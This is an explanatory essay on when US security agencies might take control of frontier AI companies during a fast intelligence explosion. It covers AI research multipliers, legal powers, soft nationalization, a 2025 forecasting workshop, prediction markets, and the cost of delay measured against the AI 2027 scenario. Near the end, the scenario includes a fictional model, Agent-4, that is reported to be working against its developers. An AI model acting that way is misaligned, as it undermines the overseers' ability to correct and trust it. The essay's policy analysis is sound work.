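# When National-Security Agencies Step Into a Fast AI Intelligence Explosion, and Why the Start Date Matters

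## What is an intelligence explosion, and what forms can government control take?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens when AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next. Analysts who take the idea seriously expect years of progress to fit into months. Many of them also expect a state's security agencies (its defense department, intelligence services and national security staff) to take tight control of the frontier companies, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some expect this before the speed-up, some during it and some after. The order matters because it takes time to build secure facilities, pass laws and train officials, however fast the research moves.

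### How AI research could feed on itself

AI research is a cycle in which a researcher picks an idea, writes code to test it, runs the code on expensive chips, reads the result and picks another idea. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, divides this work into choosing experiments and carrying them out. It predicts that AI will master carrying them out first, because code is easier to check than a judgment about which experiment is worth running. AI that does part of the cycle helps its developer find better algorithms sooner, and the next model, built with those algorithms, can do a larger part. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) treats this software loop as the classic case of an intelligence explosion. The loop could run quickly because a new algorithm can be used in the next training run almost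 at once, while a new chip design has to be manufactured first.

Two things slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments take time to run on chips no matter how fast someone writes the code. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that codes as well as the best human engineer but thirty times faster, with thirty copies for every researcher at the company. Coding would go about a hundred times faster, but their best guess is that research as a whole would go only five times faster.

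That figure of five is an AI R&D multiplier, which measures how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without it. The calendar time needed is the time humans alone would take divided by the multiplier, so at 10x, a year's progress takes about five weeks. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips.

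Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier of 5 to their superhuman coder, 25 to an AI that matches the best human researchers at lower cost and higher speed, 250 to one vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 to a superintelligence, which far outdoes the best humans at every cognitive task. They estimate that people working without AI would need roughly four years to get from the coder to the researcher. In their simulation, this step takes about four months because the multiplier rises from 5 toward 25 along the way. Their median forecast for getting from the coder to superintelligence is about a year. They admit that these are guesses. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

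*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates such speeds with a thought experiment about technology in general, not AI algorithms alone. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build an atomic bomb, would have gone from launch to Hiroshima in about three months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Leaders would have thought no faster and legislatures would have kept the same calendars, so both would have had a tenth of the time to respond to events.

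In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design and develop its own successor without human help did not yet exist and might never come. It also reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed staff and analyzed internal data that Anthropic supplied from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up overall progress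 to about 1.7 times its historical rate. That number covers more than algorithms, so it is not quite a multiplier in the sense above. It is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A speed-up of this size does not establish that an explosion will follow. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues the skeptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Anthropic has described a future in which the trend stalls, either because good research judgment may not come from larger training runs or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, and although it is not a neutral party, the measurements so far support its view.

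### What a state would want to control

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, an American research institute, described weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models, are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are spread across code, chat messages, experiment logs and people's heads, and that a spy can learn some of them from one short conversation or a glance at a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal them. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know a complete method, which conflicts with how most researchers like to work.

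A government would also care about computing power. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. AI companies rent much of that capacity from a handful of cloud providers, so a government can affect an AI company indirectly through orders to its cloud provider. Finally, a government would care about who decides when to start or stop a training run, whether to release the result, and to whom, because it can hold a copy of a model's weights without having any say in what the company trains next.

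RAND's 2024 report also introduced the usual scale for rating a developer's security, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strongest attacker the developer can keep out. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, SL1 holds off amateurs, SL3 holds off criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a nation-state has made a priority target. Reaching SL5 is slow, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins with the items that a developer must plan years in advance, such as building facilities and procuring hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets. At its upper levels they foresee isolated sites, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, some of which might need government support. A government that took legal control of a company would start with the company's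 existing defenses and would need time to improve them.

### Degrees of control, and the law behind each

Government control comes in degrees, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Degree of control | What the government gains | Main legal tool in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings and testing access | Knowledge of what models can do, sometimes before release | Voluntary agreements; the Defense Production Act for compulsory reports |
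| Security requirements in contracts | A say in how a supplier guards data, systems and staff access | Procurement law and the cybersecurity clauses in defense contracts |
| Limits on who may use a model | Power to shut out foreign or risky users | Export-control law for foreign users; much less clear for Americans |
| Power to stop training | A veto over the next model | No ready-made law; probably a new licensing statute |
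| A merged consortium | The companies' staff and chips under one direction | Antitrust protection if they join willingly; a new statute if they do not |
| Public ownership | The company itself | A purchase with money from Congress, or a compulsory taking with compensation |

The US government can exercise the lighter degrees of control with powers it already has. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, describes cooperation between the companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, as well as a June 2026 executive order that invites companies to give the government 30 days of access before a release. Contract terms bind only a company that wants the contract, but a company that also needs permits, power and chips may find it hard to turn the contract down.

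Almost every discussion of government control over AI mentions the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for defense and require firms to fill national defense orders before others. It also lets the government demand information from industry and gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on defense at the government's request. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how easily a power that rests on an executive order can lapse. In 2026 defense officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude.

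The act exists to get things made and delivered, so an order to supply the Pentagon with a model fits it fairly well, but an order to stop training one does not. Government lawyers might argue that the power to allocate facilities lets the president assign a company's data centers to other work, but the company would have good grounds to fight that in court. According to the Cairo Review, the June 2026 order expressly rejects a system of licenses or advance clearance. The same analysis reports that the government nonetheless brought about a temporary restriction on access to one Anthropic model, Fable 5, and that afterwards nobody could say clearly who had the authority to make such a decision.

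Outright ownership raises older constitutional questions. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. The government can also buy shares by agreement, as it has done with the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake gives the government influence over a company, but far less than nationalization would.

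A government can also control an AI project without owning the company that develops the model. If the government decides when training starts and stops, and acquires the finished model, the project is government-led.

### The argument for soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, gave the name "soft nationalization" to a step-by-step increase in state control over private AI companies through contracts, rules and legal powers, without a change of ownership. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted a single government project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

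They assumed that the US government puts military and technological superiority above almost everything else and would not leave a technology so important to it entirely in private hands. They thought it would take control piece by piece, since it could probably get what it wanted that way with less trouble than a full takeover. When the government built the atomic bomb, there was no private industry to absorb, whereas frontier AI by 2024 had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had integrated AI development into the rest of their businesses. Taking even just their AI divisions would wreck corporate plans and bring years of resistance from shareholders and courts. Officials also tended to believe that private competition had given America its lead, and would fear losing that lead.

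Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of levers for government control. Some affect management, such as on-site inspectors, seats on company boards, and approval of senior executives. Others restrict operations through permits for large training runs, rules about customers, and caps on computing power. A third group covers security, including clearances for researchers, classified research, and a government-held off switch. The last group is financial, ranging from a minority shareholding to a full buyout. Each set has mild and severe versions, and they expected the US government to combine them as events required. In one of their examples, intelligence about Chinese drone swarms in 2029 leads to clearances, export controls on research, and government directors on company boards. The only full takeover in their examples is of a biotech startup in 2035 whose AI has made bioweapons easy to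 design.

Critics replied that the argument treats AI as an ordinary industry. They said that share prices, lawsuits and faith in free markets strongly restrain a government that is mildly worried, but would not stop one convinced that superintelligence was close and would settle the balance of power. Such a government might leave the companies nominally private but decide what they trained, whom they hired and who could use the result, which in practice is full nationalization. The authors answered that Washington is likely to want control over a few things, such as cyber weapons and Chinese access, and has little interest in running the rest of the business. They also thought that officials would take several years to become as alarmed as AI researchers already were, and would try many of the less drastic measures in the meantime.

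That answer depends on how fast AI advances. Cheng and Katzke thought a build-up over two to five years at least as likely as a sudden takeover. If AI capability rises over a decade, a government can try the levers one by one and stop when it has enough control. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast allows about a year between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, which would leave most of the thirteen sets of levers untried when the government became alarmed. Events up to mid-2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's view well: the Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was already underway and that seizure remained an option for a crisis. But AI was adding only modestly to the pace of research during that period, and the critics' objection is about what happens later.

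The term "soft nationalization" is also too broad. It covers everything from a testing agreement to government directors on a company's board, and many American industries have inspectors and licenses without anyone calling them nationalized. A claim that soft nationalization "has begun" may therefore mean very little.

### What counts as the start

Claims about when the government will step in are similarly imprecise. By the end of 2026, the US government had been testing frontier models for some time but had no general power to halt a training run. It had stepped in early if testing counts, but had not yet done so if stepping in requires control. The start date is more useful when defined strictly, as the time when security agencies begin to direct frontier AI development. Briefings and tests before then are preparation, which may start years earlier or barely happen at all.

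A start date can also be either a calendar date or a stage of AI capability, and when forecasts change, so does the calendar date on which a given stage is expected. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November he and his co-authors, Lifland and colleagues, all thought it likely to arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If officials had decided in August to take charge in January 2028, they would have been about a year early by Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, but too late by the November forecast.

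Tying the step to capability avoids this problem but requires somebody to notice when AI reaches the chosen level. Anthropic's safety policy sets such a threshold, which is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Around the start of November 2026, the company told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026) compared the policy with METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks later, which at a multiplier of 10 is enough time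 for about three years' worth of algorithmic progress.

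## When did analysts expect the government to step in, and how sure were they?

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people do) by 2027 or 2028. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, gave a similar date. Professional forecasters and policy experts who considered a version of the question that year were much less confident. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold.

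### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce new kinds of weapons and make the existing American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A government that believed this would not leave the technology to a startup. Few officials believed it in 2024, so most of his argument is about how they would come to believe it.

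He thought visible progress in AI would do much to persuade the government to step in, because each advance would make the next easier to believe in. By 2025 or 2026, he expected AI to earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, he expected AI agents to be automating software engineering and other office jobs on a wide scale.

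Then something would frighten people. An AI might help a novice make a bioweapon or hack into critical systems on its own, or officials might discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner thought discovery of the spying was fairly likely to be a major part of the eventual trigger, because every senator and security official would have a strong opinion about it.

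After that, he expected leading scientists, executives and officials to agree that superintelligence was close. He thought the mood in Washington would change around 2026 or 2027 and the project would start between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. The researchers would not have to become government employees. The arrangement would be something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government. He expected the intelligence explosion to be underway by 2028 or 2029, so the government would take charge roughly a year before it.

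Aschenbrenner cites Covid to show that Washington can move this fast. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He sees the same pattern in the atomic bomb, which most scientists thought a remote possibility until experiments changed their minds. Both cases are good evidence that the US government can act on an enormous scale once a danger is close, but weaker evidence for his dates because, as he says himself, the government acted late both times. If officials treat AI as they treated Covid, they will take charge when AI research is already speeding up and will have lost the year of preparation.

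Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, though he also thinks a government project is the least bad option. He argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that commercial rivals would race through the most dangerous period. Even if these reasons are sound, they support the prediction only if officials in Washington come to share them soon enough. Aschenbrenner is sure they will, but his evidence is mainly the two historical cases. He is less sure that the result will be good, and he calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question.

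He also leaves the date open. "One important free variable is not if but when," he writes. Officials might understand what is happening a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, or only in the middle of it. He prefers the earlier date because the government would need the time to tighten security, prepare key officials and get a merged company working. If it stepped in at the very end, spies would already have the weights and the secrets. But his conclusion is conditional: "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." Someone who thinks the government may never take over has to decide whether it should before asking how soon.

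### Does military importance lead to a state project?

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), accepts Aschenbrenner's premises but rejects his conclusion. He grants that spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency may each grow a hundredfold, that the resulting AI could automate all cognitive jobs, and that armed forces will find it essential. But he compares AI to electricity, which also spread quickly. Every factory that makes tanks or missiles depends on electricity, yet private firms developed it and still generate most of it. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories. The government buys these things, but often it is not the largest customer.

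Tabarrok argues that a government can protect a military advantage without controlling everything that goes into it. A country with electricity and jet engines cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers, so the Air Force can guard the last few steps of production and leave the earlier ones open. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees an unusually large part of the production process.

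He expects AI to be more like electricity, since a raw model needs software tools and private information before it has any military use. He cites a figure from Aschenbrenner's own essays. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a program that gives a model tools to act on its own, solved between 14% and 23%. If the tools and the private information matter that much, the Pentagon can keep them secret and buy the model on the open market.

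Readers soon objected to the comparison because electricity has no single expensive component that a rival could steal, whereas a frontier model has its weights, and the surrounding software is fairly easy to copy. This objection has more force for an intelligence explosion than for ordinary weapons, because a rival that stole an AI able to do AI research could put it to work at once without also needing military secrets. Tabarrok's argument is strongest if AI arrives gradually as an input to thousands of products, and weaker for a system whose main use is to build its successor.

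In March 2025, an AI safety writer agreed that the government will probably want control but argued that this doesn't depend on a consensus in Washington. Officials in the security agencies work on the balance of power, so they are likely to see the importance of AI before elected politicians do, and they could act without waiting for them. Two officials might visit each frontier company and ask politely to follow its progress. They would say that the request was unofficial and suggest keeping it that way, since Congress could make a spectacle of it. A company tempted to refuse would have to consider the broad laws on exporting military technology. The officials' access could then grow into influence, and eventually into formal control.

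The legal part of this argument is shaky because the writer claimed no expertise in law and got the list of relevant statutes from chatbots. Watching a company is also very different from directing it. An official who receives a weekly briefing has no power to stop a training run and no money for a secure data center, which Congress would have to fund. Still, the argument makes it plausible that government control would begin quietly and in small steps, so outsiders might struggle to date its start even years later. The writer was not confident that control would come in time to matter.

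How early officials become alarmed may also depend on which abilities AI acquires first. If AI could do many ordinary jobs for several years before it could do AI research, officials would see the economic effects and have time to bring the largest stocks of chips under control. They would not have that time if the AI that alarmed them could already do the research. Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that the gap between the two will be short, because AI has visibly begun to take over the job of writing code, which also seems to be the part of AI research it is mastering first.

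### The 2025 forecasting workshop

Aschenbrenner and his critics didn't put numbers on their views. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran a workshop to get numerical estimates and published the results in 2025 as *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organizers invited 26 people from a list of 82 candidates, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

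The organizers needed a milestone precise enough to forecast, so they chose an AI that makes algorithmic research at a leading company ten times faster, and named it AIR-10. Its AI R&D multiplier, as defined earlier, is 10. In principle, one could test a candidate by giving some research teams ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022, giving other teams one week with the candidate, and asking judges to compare the results without knowing which teams produced them. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's scale, AIR-10 falls between the superhuman coder, at 5, and the AI that matches the best human researchers, at 25, so it belongs to an early stage of the intelligence explosion.

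Participants assumed that someone in the United States would develop the world's first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project, in the strict sense defined earlier, would build and acquire it.

The three-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). After some training in quantifying uncertainty, each participant wrote down a forecast and the reasons for it alone. They then saw everyone else's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts, which the organizers averaged. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, but it does not ask the group to reach a consensus, because the organizers thought that a consensus on a question this hard would give a false sense of certainty.

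The average of the final answers was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%, so participants thought that learning more could make a government-led project seem either unlikely or more likely than not.

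Three hours of evidence and argument did little to change the participants' answers. Differences between their first answers accounted for about 90% of the differences between their last ones, and the average interval widened very slightly. The group also had only eleven people. The policy experts may have given the higher figure because they know how government works, or because people who have worked in government tend to expect more of it. A 12-point gap between groups of five and six people is too little to tell which. There is also little evidence that this kind of exercise is accurate over a decade. The organizers could point to only two studies of the Delphi method over long periods, and they warned that the true uncertainty might be wider than the intervals.

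Participants also divided the 34% among five forms that a successful project could take.

| Form of the project | Average forecast | A reason it might happen | A reason it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% | It avoids having to pick a winner and may need little public money | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company builds AIR-10 under a voluntary contract | 9% | The company wants to build it anyway and gains funding and some legal protection | Congress would have to provide money, and it can be slow |
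| One government lab does all the work | 4% | The government could ban private research and hire the researchers | Government labs are far behind in chips and talent |
| A government lab takes over a company's project partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could make officials act drastically | It has little political support, and staff might resign in protest |
| The government legally compels one company to do the work | 3% | It would be a quick answer to an adversary's breakthrough | Companies already want to build AIR-10 |

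The two cooperative forms account for about two-thirds of the total, which fits Aschenbrenner's picture of a defense contractor or joint venture. Outright nationalization mid-project gets 4%. Some of the category boundaries are a little odd. Any project with two or more labs counts as a consortium, whatever pressure the government used to assemble it, so that category is broader than the others. And if the government seized a company before the final project began, the result would count as a government lab.

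Participants gave a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a successful government-led project, with experts at 53% and forecasters at 40%. National security would be the main reason for such a project, and the Defense Department has a large budget that both parties tend to support. But the Energy Department has more high-performance computing and long experience running laboratories with private partners. Military control might also shut out foreign researchers, whom the leading companies employ in large numbers.

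Multiplying 34% by 46% gives a roughly 16% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would direct the first AIR-10 from the beginning of its training. The chance of control by security agencies in general may be slightly higher, since the president's national security staff could direct a project housed at the Energy Department.

### How often the government led past projects

Midway through the workshop, the organizers showed participants data on 35 American inventions and projects, sorted into five reference classes, which are groups of past cases that share a relevant feature with the thing being forecast. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, each of which cost more than 0.1% of US GDP. It had led 63% of the ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, and 57% of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses. It had led 40% of general-purpose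 technologies, which spread through the whole economy, and 23% of historically significant AI models.

AIR-10 would arguably belong to all five classes. To combine them, IAPS built a tool in which users give each class a weight according to how relevant they think it is. The tool then estimates by linear regression how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of a government-led project, and applies the estimates to a technology with all five features. With equal weights the result is 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. (A plain average of the five percentages would be 52%.)

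Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of these data, yet the group finished at 34%. Much of the difference probably comes from facts about the present that a table of past inventions leaves out. Participants pointed out that government labs are far behind the companies, that the US government prefers to let the private sector lead, and that AIR-10 might be only a few years away. One also noted that government-led technology projects have become rarer since the Cold War.

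The megaproject figure in particular deserves less than equal weight. Governments tend to lead very expensive projects because nobody else can pay for them. Private investors already fund frontier AI on an enormous scale, so that reason is much weaker here. Participants do not seem to have discounted megaprojects, since those who said which data had influenced them mentioned that class most often. Someone who relied mainly on the record of AI itself would start near 23%, below even the forecasters' average.

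A related count covers 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023, with one case counted at half weight. It uses a looser test, which is whether the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about how to develop and use the technology. About 28% of the innovations met that test. The share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects that would cost more than a billion dollars in today's economy and 24% for cheaper ones. If the rivalry with China amounts to a cold war, the estimate for AGI is around 30%.

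That is close to the workshop's 34%, but the agreement is weak support because both counts draw on similar lists of inventions and depend on which moment is treated as the invention. The second count classifies the airplane as a private invention because the Wright brothers had no government backing. But by the Second World War, Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all working for the government. By the same rule, AI would already be a private invention, because the pioneers of neural networks worked with little government involvement. A forecaster has to decide, without help from the counts, whether AIR-10 is more like the first flight or the wartime bomber fleet.

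### Why the government might be too late

Participants often cited timing as a reason a government-led project might not build AIR-10. Four of the eleven thought AIR-10 could arrive within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government to plan and carry out a project. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, once they realized its strategic importance. One thought officials might not notice AIR-10 at all. Another common reason, given by four participants, was that the government would prefer a supporting role.

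The worry about attention is a problem for Aschenbrenner's sequence, which begins with capabilities that Washington cannot overlook. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon would certainly qualify, but one that makes research teams ten times faster mostly affects what happens inside the company that owns it. Outsiders may see only a busy year of product releases. One participant expected AI companies to pass the threshold "easily" and "without any government attention", so the milestone that matters most for the speed of an intelligence explosion could be one of the hardest for officials to see.

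Participants also doubted that the government would step in during a training run. Two said officials were more likely to nationalize a company after seeing an impressive result, since they might not realize beforehand that a run was on course for AIR-10. Another disagreed, arguing that the government was probably well aware of progress inside American companies and unlikely to be surprised by such a result.

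The time available affects both whether there is a government project and what kind is possible. If AIR-10 comes within a few years, the government would almost certainly have to rely on the companies' own staff, through a contract or a consortium. It would have time to build a capable laboratory of its own only if AIR-10 came later. A shock could prompt the government to respond differently, and five participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if an adversary developed very advanced capabilities.

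Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher, which would be well beyond AIR-10, is likely to arrive during 2027. For a government-led project to build AIR-10 first on that schedule, the government would have to take charge before a training run that could begin within months. If this forecast is right and government moves as slowly as the workshop participants think, the chance of a government-led AIR-10 is well below 34%. The workshop's figure covered everything up to 2035, so it included futures with far more time to prepare.

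### What the 34% leaves out

Under the workshop's definition, a company could build AIR-10 privately even if the government was deeply involved. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives two examples. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it, but the president never does, and the company releases the model as it likes. This still counts as private development because the government never acquires the model. In the other, a law requires any company that trains a model with certain military uses to hand over a copy, but officials play no part in the training. This is also private because the government did not decide when training started or stopped. A combination of the two could count as government development.

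The definition also excludes a government that takes control a month after AIR-10 arrives, or one that lets private companies build AIR-10 and then builds the first superintelligence itself. Several participants thought officials might care more about such later milestones. The remaining 66% therefore includes futures in which the government never takes control and others in which it takes complete control a little later, including the one Aschenbrenner feared, where Washington realizes midway through the explosion what is happening. The 34% is best read as the probability of an early start. The workshop did not estimate how likely the government is to take control eventually.

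The definition is less strict in other ways. Officials don't have to make day-to-day technical decisions, and the company can keep its own copy of the model. A project would count as government-led if a contract gave the government formal authority over when to train and a copy of the model it could use freely, even if the researchers noticed little change in their work.

### Newer forecasts

Crowd forecasts have been lower. IAPS compared its result with one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In early 2025, those users gave a 13% chance that a government group would develop the first "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. By July 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) was 15%. On a similar question, *Will the research group that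 is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), Metaculus users gave a 10% chance in early 2025 that the first AGI would come from a government project, and an 11% chance in October 2026.

Part of the gap between these figures and the workshop's 34% may come from the wording. If a private company built AGI under a defense contract, many people would say a for-profit company had built it, but the same project could count as government-led in the workshop. Only 8 of the workshop's 34 percentage points were for projects completed by a single government lab, which is close to Metaculus users' estimate.

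Forecasts are somewhat higher for questions about a takeover before a fixed date. On Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), the estimated chance of a takeover before 2029 rose from 20% in November 2025 to 23% by June 2026. Users thought milder measures more likely, which fits the idea of soft nationalization. In October 2025 they gave a 36% chance that the government would require security clearances for the people leading research on the top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028, according to a list of related forecasts on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024).

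Betting markets have given higher odds, though on very little trading. Octagon AI, a site that tracks such markets, reported in June 2026 that traders on the exchange Kalshi gave a 40% chance that the US government would take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030. Only 419 contracts had changed hands, and a takeover of any private AI company, however small, would count. In December 2024 traders on Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* also gave 40%, for a version of Aschenbrenner's prediction. That market resolves "yes" only if at least 200 researchers move to a secure site, the project is mainly concerned with national security, and a trillion dollars is spent on computing, all before 2029. One trader objected that the trillion dollars alone was a very high bar, and another that such a project would probably be secret, which would make any "no"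 hard to trust. The Manifold price is probably too high, because it is hard to see why something so specific should be twice as likely as the broader takeover that Metaculus users put at 20%.

Metaculus users have also forecast the date directly. In July 2025, the median forecast on *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was June 2027, with a 12% chance that no such project would begin before 2050. By October 2026, the median had moved back eight months to February 2028, which is still inside Aschenbrenner's window. The newer forecast also put a quarter of the probability before July 10, 2026, which had already passed with the question still open, so many users had probably not updated their predictions for some time. Metaculus users expected the first general AI around November 2030 and gave a government project only an 11% chance of building it.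 Together, these forecasts suggest that the government would launch a project more than two years before AGI arrives, but that a private company would probably build AGI first.

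## What does a delay cost once AI research speeds up?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how the US government might respond to an intelligence explosion. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of what a real government would do. But it gives the speed of research at almost every step, so readers can work out how much research would be done during each month the government delayed.

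### The government's steps in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain develops models called Agent-1 to Agent-5. In early 2026, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain an AI R&D multiplier of 1.5. The table shows what the government does as the multiplier rises and how much algorithmic progress OpenBrain would make in three months at each multiplier.

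| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain's multiplier | What the government does | Algorithmic progress in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3x | Officials discuss nationalization. The president puts it off and adds security rules to OpenBrain's defense contract, too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights | 9 months |
| May | 4x | The contract now requires security clearances for staff | 1 year |
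| June | 10x | Nothing new | 2.5 years |
| August | 25x (DeepCent: 10x) | The White House grasps what is happening, has employees wiretapped and plans to use the Defense Production Act | 6.25 years |
| September | 50x | Nothing new | 12.5 years |
| October | At least 50x | Officials join a committee that manages OpenBrain | At least 12.5 years |

(The authors give the 4x figure for March, so the true figure for May would be somewhat higher.)

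In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, whose officials care most about its hacking ability. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. Advisers from the tech industry warn the president that nationalization would ruin the company's ability to produce further advances, and he decides to wait. China, which has spent years planting spies in the company, then copies Agent-2's weights in less than two hours. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team only after the theft.

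The clearances come too late as well. OpenBrain has until July to get its staff cleared, but it developed Agent-3 in March. One spy also gets through the clearance process and sends China the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before being caught through wiretaps in August.

In the AI 2027 scenario, officials find it easy to dismiss the early speed-up, because research going two or three times as fast looks like the effect of hiring good assistants. By August they can see that AI is doing most of the research. They draw up plans to take computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors and give it to OpenBrain, ask the Pentagon how it would attack Chinese data centers, and agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. But OpenBrain still decides what to train. If the start date is when security agencies begin to direct development, it comes in October, after a whistleblower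 tells the *New York Times* that OpenBrain's Agent-4 model may be working against its developers.

### The arithmetic of waiting

If the multiplier stays constant, the cost of a delay is easy to calculate:

algorithmic progress during the delay = multiplier × length of the delay

When the multiplier changes during a delay, one can add up the progress for each month. In 2027, OpenBrain makes 3 months of progress in February, a total of 12 in March through May, 20 in June and July, 25 in August and 50 in September. That adds up to 110 months, so an eight-month delay amounts to just over nine years of progress at the speed of human researchers.

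Most of the progress comes at the end, with August and September accounting for 75 of the 110 months. About two-thirds of it therefore happens after the White House has understood the situation. Waiting from February to May would have meant missing only about a year of progress. A government that waits for clear proof of an intelligence explosion will therefore still be waiting during the months when AI progress is fastest.

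A second formula gives the last date on which a government can usefully act:

latest useful start date = date when control is needed − lead time

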